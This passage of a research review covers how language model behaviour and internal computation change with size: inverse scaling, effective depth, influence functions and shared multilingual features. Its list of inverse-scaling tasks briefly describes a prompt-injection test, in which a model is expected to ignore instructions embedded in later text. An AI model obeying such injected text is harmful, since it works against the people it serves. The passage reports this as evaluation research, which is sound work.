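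The theorems explain sensitivity to random label errors better than they explain why a large model reverses its answers when every label is swapped. Swapping a few labels is a kind of noise, but swapping all of them gives a consistent rule. In the regression network, the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels in the prompt, so reversing every label exactly reverses the prediction. In the parity network, the neurons come in pairs that cancel the effect of a reversal, so the prediction stays the same. Both results hold at any size, so neither network can reproduce the case where a large model reverses its answers and a small one does not.

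### When larger models keep to what they memorised

On some tasks, larger models are worse at following the prompt. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, collected such tasks through a public contest, which received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. They attribute four of the winning tasks to a strong prior:

- **Resisting Correction:** the model has to repeat a sentence that contains a small mistake, without correcting it.
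- **Memo Trap:** it has to write a phrase that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently.
- **Redefine:** a prompt gives a familiar symbol a new value, for example π = 462, and the question depends on the new value.
- **Prompt Injection:** the model has to ignore any further instructions in the text that follows, and that text contains one.

People given a sample of these questions always agreed with the intended answers, but larger models often did worse on them than smaller ones. GPT-4, one of the most capable models at the time, also corrected a spelling mistake it was supposed to repeat. On Prompt Injection, performance improved with scale and then declined.

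Both results could hold if the prior and the evidence from the prompt strengthen with model size at rates that differ between tasks. Larger models memorise more text word for word, so their expectation of how a famous quotation ends should strengthen quickly with size. In the animal and food tasks, the influence of the examples grew faster than the influence of the words' meaning. This explanation is an inference, since McKenzie and colleagues did not measure the prior and the prompt evidence separately.

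The prompts also differ in how much evidence they give against the model's prior. In a swapped-label prompt, every example contradicts the labels' ordinary meaning. The example McKenzie and colleagues print for Resisting Correction starts with two correct sentences and an exact copy of each, which fit both "copy the sentence" and "write the sentence correctly". Only the instruction to repeat the input favours copying, so the prompt gives little evidence against a strong prior for correct spelling. Adding examples in which the copy keeps a mistake would test this explanation.

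These trends may also reverse at larger sizes. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports results for PaLM models on all 11 tasks. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four.

A model may also follow its prompt only partly. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) tested eight models that estimate physical quantities from images, with a scale supplied in the prompt. When the supplied scale was made ten times as large, four of the models typically gave answers only about five times as large. Every model, including the strongest, was most accurate at the ordinary scale. These results would fit a compromise between the prompt and the sizes the models have learned for familiar objects. The experiment did not isolate the effect of model size.

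### What else differs between small and large models

Most comparisons of language models by size also change something else. PaLM gives the best comparison in the 2023 study because its three versions had the same training data and procedure. The comparison within OpenAI's models is much weaker. Lu and colleagues had to assume that the InstructGPT and Codex models increase in size in the order listed, and they did not know whether InstructGPT started from the same base models as GPT-3. The low accuracy of text-davinci-002 may be due partly to its training and partly to its size.

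Training data can matter more than parameter count. Gao and Gao found readers in the 0.6-billion version of Qwen3, but OLMo-2 1B, a larger model from another family, never developed them during training and did not learn to use arbitrary labels. *Feedback That Backfires (2026)*, a study of why small models repeat a tool call that has just failed, also found that models of similar size from different families could differ greatly, although within a family the tendency was weaker in the larger model. A line fitted to all the models reached zero tendency at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moved this estimate to between 20 and 79 billion.

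Training compute is a separate variable from parameter count. McKenzie and colleagues define a larger model as one with more training compute, from more parameters or more data. They warn that comparing model families by compute can mislead because families combine parameters and data in different proportions. One way to separate the effects of parameters and data is to test a model of fixed size at different points in its training. McKenzie and colleagues did this with Anthropic models, from 34 million to 400 billion training tokens, and *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) applied the same idea to 12 tasks on which larger models do worse.

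Fine-tuning is a further complication because its effect varies between models. It stopped Flan-PaLM from going below 50% but left the balance in Qwen3-4B almost unchanged. Many small models people test today are instruction-tuned, so comparing them with the base models of 2023 mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of size.

Parameter count also combines width and depth. The Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters both have 28 layers, and those with 4 and 8 billion both have 36, so within each pair the extra parameters come from wider layers. In both pairs the wider model followed swapped labels more. The margin rose from −0.03 to +0.14 in the smaller pair and from +0.35 to +1.05 in the larger pair. The first increase is small, and the models in a pair may also differ in how they were trained. The models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters differ in both width and depth,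 and no two of the four models differ only in depth.

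## What larger language models do with their extra layers

Deeper language models usually score higher than shallower ones. The extra layers could help by carrying out steps that a shallower model has too few layers for, or by splitting the same work into smaller steps. Splitting is possible because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so two layers can each add half of what one layer would. Researchers have studied the layers of pretrained models with public weights, such as Qwen and Meta's Llama, to find out which happens.

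### Two halves of a deep model

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Most of their experiments used the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They measured the size of each layer's output relative to the residual stream it is added to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Near the middle, the layers also switched from mostly cancelling information in the stream to mostly strengthening it.

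They then skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on each later layer:

effect = size of (later layer's normal output − its output after the skip) / size of its normal output

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers computed much more than skipping one in the second half. Layers in the second half still mattered about as much as those in the first half for the token being predicted, but they seem to contribute to the prediction without building on one another.

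If a layer computes an intermediate result, the model should use that result at later tokens. To test this, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect only at later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for some layers at the very top.

They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the stream after an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. From around the middle of the network, these predictions moved quickly towards the final one. They conclude that the second half mainly adjusts the probabilities of the next token. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process, in which the early layers favour common words and later layers replace them with words that fit the context.

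The split in the middle is common, but the Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters was an exception. Its lower layers hardly built on each other's results from earlier positions, and it started combining information across positions only around layer 40.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

Csordás and colleagues summarised how deep a computation goes with

depth score = sum of (layer number × effect of skipping that layer) / sum of the effects

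The score is the average layer number, weighted by the size of each layer's effect. If four layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2, and if all four have equal effects, it is 2.5. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts needed to answer a question. The effects were measured on later tokens, with 20 examples per level.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model can write out the solution to a hard maths problem over many tokens, each of which may need no more computation than a token in the solution to an easy problem. Averaging over tokens can also hide differences. Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of a multi-token answer needs more layers than the rest. If the first of four tokens needed ten extra layers and the others needed none, the average would rise by only 2.5 layers.

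Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided both problems by using questions with a one-word answer. Each prompt described a chain of family relations. For example, given that John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, the model had to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The chains had 2 to 10 links, and the pretrained models had up to 14 billion parameters.

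In most of the smaller models, the logit lens showed the answer emerging at the same layer for short and long chains. In four larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it emerged several layers earlier for short chains. The smaller models did badly on chains of every length, so they may not have had a working procedure that could use more layers for longer chains.

To find where the model used a relation in the story, Curth and colleagues also swapped that relation and restored the original activations at one layer and position. Longer chains generally made the models start combining information in earlier layers. In GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on the task, the use of depth varied more clearly with chain length, especially when the fine-tuning was not designed to preserve general language ability.

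Training can change how a model uses its layers. The models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic all used more layers for later steps of a calculation, but fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic barely changed how it used its layers. They also found that MoEUT, a transformer that reuses the same layers several times, used more of its depth than a standard transformer. On longer multiplication and division problems, MoEUT got 63% right when it did not have to learn to predict the question and 36% when it did. The standard transformer got 48% and 41%. Questions are often unpredictable, and learning to predict them may take up layers that could otherwise work on the answer.

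### Matching a small model to a large one

Csordás and colleagues directly compared two Qwen 2.5 models of different depths, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's residual stream from the small model's.

Csordás and colleagues compared a 28-layer model with a larger 48-layer one and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, the state after 14 layers of the small model corresponds best to the state after about 24 layers of the large one. If the large model did everything the small one does and then continued with new steps, its first 28 layers should match the small model's one by one, and its last 20 should be hard to predict from the small model. The researchers conclude that the large model is more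 likely a stretched version of the small one than a model that does entirely new computations.

The experiment used only one pair of models, and training the maps took 80 days on a single graphics processor. Some matching by relative depth is unavoidable, because both models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the next one. The error is measured over the whole stream, so a small component that exists only in the large model would hardly affect it. The result is good evidence about how most of the computation is spread over the layers, but it can't rule out that the large model uses a new procedure for a particular task.

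### Effective depth across sizes and training

The effective depth of a model is roughly the number of layers it uses before it switches from building up information to adjusting its prediction. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured it in Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. One measure is the layer at which the updates switch from cancelling to strengthening the stream. Another uses the logit lens and takes the layer at which the gap between the early and final predictions falls below half its maximum. For the base models on GSM8K, these layers were at the following shares of total depth:

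| Qwen 2.5 base model | Layers | Updates start strengthening the stream | Gap to the final prediction halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 61% | 82% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 43% | 86% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 65% | 85% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 91% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models use more layers but a similar share of them. The 7-billion-parameter model's 43% looks like an outlier, since the same measure gave 61% on their other two datasets. The two measures also give different effective depths, one about two thirds of the way through the model and the other close to the end. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are unstable. For a small reasoning model, the logit lens gave an effective depth of layer 1 on one dataset and layers 20 and 24 on the others.

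Reasoning training did not increase effective depth. The researchers compared the base models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of thought. On GSM8K, the first measure put the boundary at layer 30 for both 14-billion-parameter versions. At 32 billion parameters, it was at layer 42 for the reasoning model and layer 46 for the base model. The improved reasoning therefore probably comes from writing more steps rather than from deeper computation per token. Harder datasets also made little difference. For the 14-billion base model, the boundary was at layer 27 on everyday language questions and layer 30 on both school and competition maths.

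*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) proposes a less optimistic account, in which the fraction of depth a model cannot yet use grows as models get deeper. In its experiments, running the same layers repeatedly raised effective depth faster than adding separate layers did. At the largest training budget, effective depth reached 18 layers with repeated layers and 14 with separate ones. Like the MoEUT results, this suggests that models leave depth unused partly because every layer has its own weights.

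### Stretching a known computation

Nobody knows the full procedure that larger pretrained language models supposedly stretch over more layers. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial languages for which the best procedure is known. Each sentence comes from a tree. A symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens.

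The best way to predict the next token is belief propagation, which computes the probabilities of the hidden symbols in the tree. Here it takes three steps up from the tokens to larger and larger phrases, then four steps down towards the next token. These seven steps depend on each other.

Doshi and colleagues mostly trained transformers with eight layers. Activations at successive layers predicted the beliefs that the procedure computes at successive steps, which is direct evidence that the networks approximate it. They then varied the number of layers. Each network learned two languages that share the upper part of the tree but not the lower part, so the representations of a sentence and its translation should be most similar midway through the procedure. With more layers, the rise and fall in similarity spread out over the whole network instead of finishing in seven layers. Networks still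 need a minimum depth, as in the state-tracking tasks, but extra layers above it did not change the procedure they learned.

The evidence for stretching itself is indirect, because it relies on the similarity curve, which several procedures could produce. The amount and type of training data did change the procedure. When few or no training sentences mixed the two languages, networks could learn a five-step shortcut that replaces the whole way down with a single step. This shortcut requires every sentence to have the same tree shape, so Doshi and colleagues do not expect it in natural language.

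Stretching a computation can still change the answers, as it may have done in the regression experiments.

### Which training examples matter

Other studies have found clearer differences between small and large models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, compared four of Anthropic's pretrained models, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They estimated how much a model's answer would change if a given sequence were added to its training data:

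influence ≈ −(gradient of the answer's log probability) · (curvature)⁻¹ · (gradient of the error on the training sequence)

The gradients measure how the answer and the error respond to small changes in the weights, and the curvature corrects for how sensitive the model's outputs are to each change. Influence is high when a small training step on the sequence would make the answer more likely.

They searched at least 10 million training sequences for most queries. In the smallest model, influential sequences often shared only words with the query, while in the largest they were more often about the same thing:

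| Query | An influential sequence for the 810-million model | An influential sequence for the 52-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| A sum about selling clips to friends | A court case about clips on a lift cable | A worked calculation of an average number of friends |
| Binary search code with the variable names A, B, C and D | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | Binary search code in Java |
| An AI refusing a trade that would cause a "race to the bottom" | A comment on parody that contains the same phrase | A discussion of how to design an AI agent's objectives |
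| How inflation is measured | An economics text that names the Consumer Price Index | An economics text that names the Consumer Price Index |

The last row shows that the difference disappears for simple facts. The researchers chose the examples for illustration, and some are not the top-ranked sequences. Many of the answers came from a fine-tuned assistant, so a small pretrained model might never have written them.

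Influence functions describe small changes around the trained weights, so they probably miss larger reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a new circuit. Grosse and colleagues also looked only at the MLP weights. Even in the large model, a training sequence had almost no influence if the phrases related to the answer came before those related to the prompt. A model can therefore show a more abstract pattern of influence and still depend fairly mechanically on word order.

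### Sharing between languages

Grosse and colleagues also translated two English queries into Korean and Turkish. For the smallest model, the English training sequences that most influenced the original queries had almost no influence on the translations, but this influence grew steadily with model size.

Anthropic researchers later found a similar trend inside the models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku through features, which are patterns of activity that a separately trained network extracts from the model. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active and led to a feature for largeness. The model then expressed this idea in the language of the question. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between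 languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

The two models represent the task differently. A model that stores "opposite" once can apply what it learned in English to French, while a model with separate versions has to learn it twice. But the two models may also have had different training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested the effect of data by retraining models on different mixtures of languages. Shared representations formed even when no language dominated the mixture, so they do not depend on translating everything into English.

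The experiments with artificial languages suggest that large language models could share more between languages partly because they usually train on more text than small ones. With the size of the network fixed, Doshi and colleagues found that its internal representations of a sentence and its translation became more similar as the amount of training data grew. To store shared information in the same directions for both languages, the network also needed sentences that mix the two. The amount of data required was inversely proportional to the share of mixed phrases, so a network needs about ten times the data if that share is a tenth as large.

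### Circuits in one head or in dozens

Size can also affect how many components carry out a procedure. Researchers often assume that circuits, the groups of components behind a particular behaviour, are more spread out in larger models, but Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of the attention heads matters more.

In standard attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped kind. The tasks were:

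- working out who receives something in a sentence such as "Sara and Tom went out, and Tom gave a mango to"
- continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens by copying what came next the first time
- recalling simple facts, such as a country's capital

For each task, he removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%. The table gives the number of heads removed. The counts for facts come from questions that all three models in a family could answer.

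| Model | Finding the recipient | Copying | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Model family predicts these counts much better than model size does, especially for copying and facts. The smallest Pythia model could not do the copying task, so its count for that task means little. For the smallest Qwen model, the paper reports eight heads for facts in its text but one in its table. The discrepancy matters because Venkatesh argues that the circuit for facts collapses into a single head above a critical size. In a separate test, removing all the heads in the first layer cut accuracy on facts by 36% in the smallest Qwen model and by more than 90% in the other two, which supports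 some change with size.

Part of the difference between families may come from what counts as a head. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, so removing one set affects seven query heads. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was also in the first layer for both facts and finding the recipient. Every later layer depends on the first, so removing part of it may damage the model in general rather than break a task-specific circuit. Removing heads from other layers did no damage, but that does not test whether removing the first-layer head causes general damage. Measuring how its removal affects the model on unrelated text would test this.

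Even if attention design does concentrate circuits in fewer heads, the head counts do not show that the two families use different algorithms, because the same copying procedure could run in six heads of one model and 28 of another.

### Why both findings can hold

The evidence for stretching concerns how a model distributes its work over its layers, while influence functions and shared features tell us more about what it represents at each stage. A larger model could therefore go through the same stages as a smaller one but use more general representations in each. In the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues found the most abstract patterns of influence in the middle layers. Influence in the upper layers had more to do with the exact words of the answer, as we would expect if later layers mainly adjust the next-token prediction.

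Some of the more general representations may come from width, because a wider residual stream has room for more features. Hu and colleagues suggest that wider models gain new capabilities and deeper ones mainly gain precision. Their measurements of effective depth do not test this, though the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models have the same number of layers and a similar effective depth on most measures. More training data could also produce more general representations, as in the artificial languages.

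Size can also change the strength of a procedure that small models already have, as in the flipped-label experiments. This change can reverse the model's answer, but a linear map between whole layers would probably miss it.

Public model families can't show which property of a larger model causes its different behaviour, because several properties change at once. Qwen2.5's 14- and 32-billion-parameter models have 48 and 64 layers, but the larger one also has about 1.7 times as many parameters per layer. The two smaller base models that Hu and colleagues used had extra training in maths, unlike the two larger ones. Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in attention, training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh notes that isolating the effect of attention would require training otherwise identical models with each attention design. For depth, the equivalent experiment would be to train language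 models with the same width and data but different numbers of layers, then measure their effective depth and how much they share between languages.
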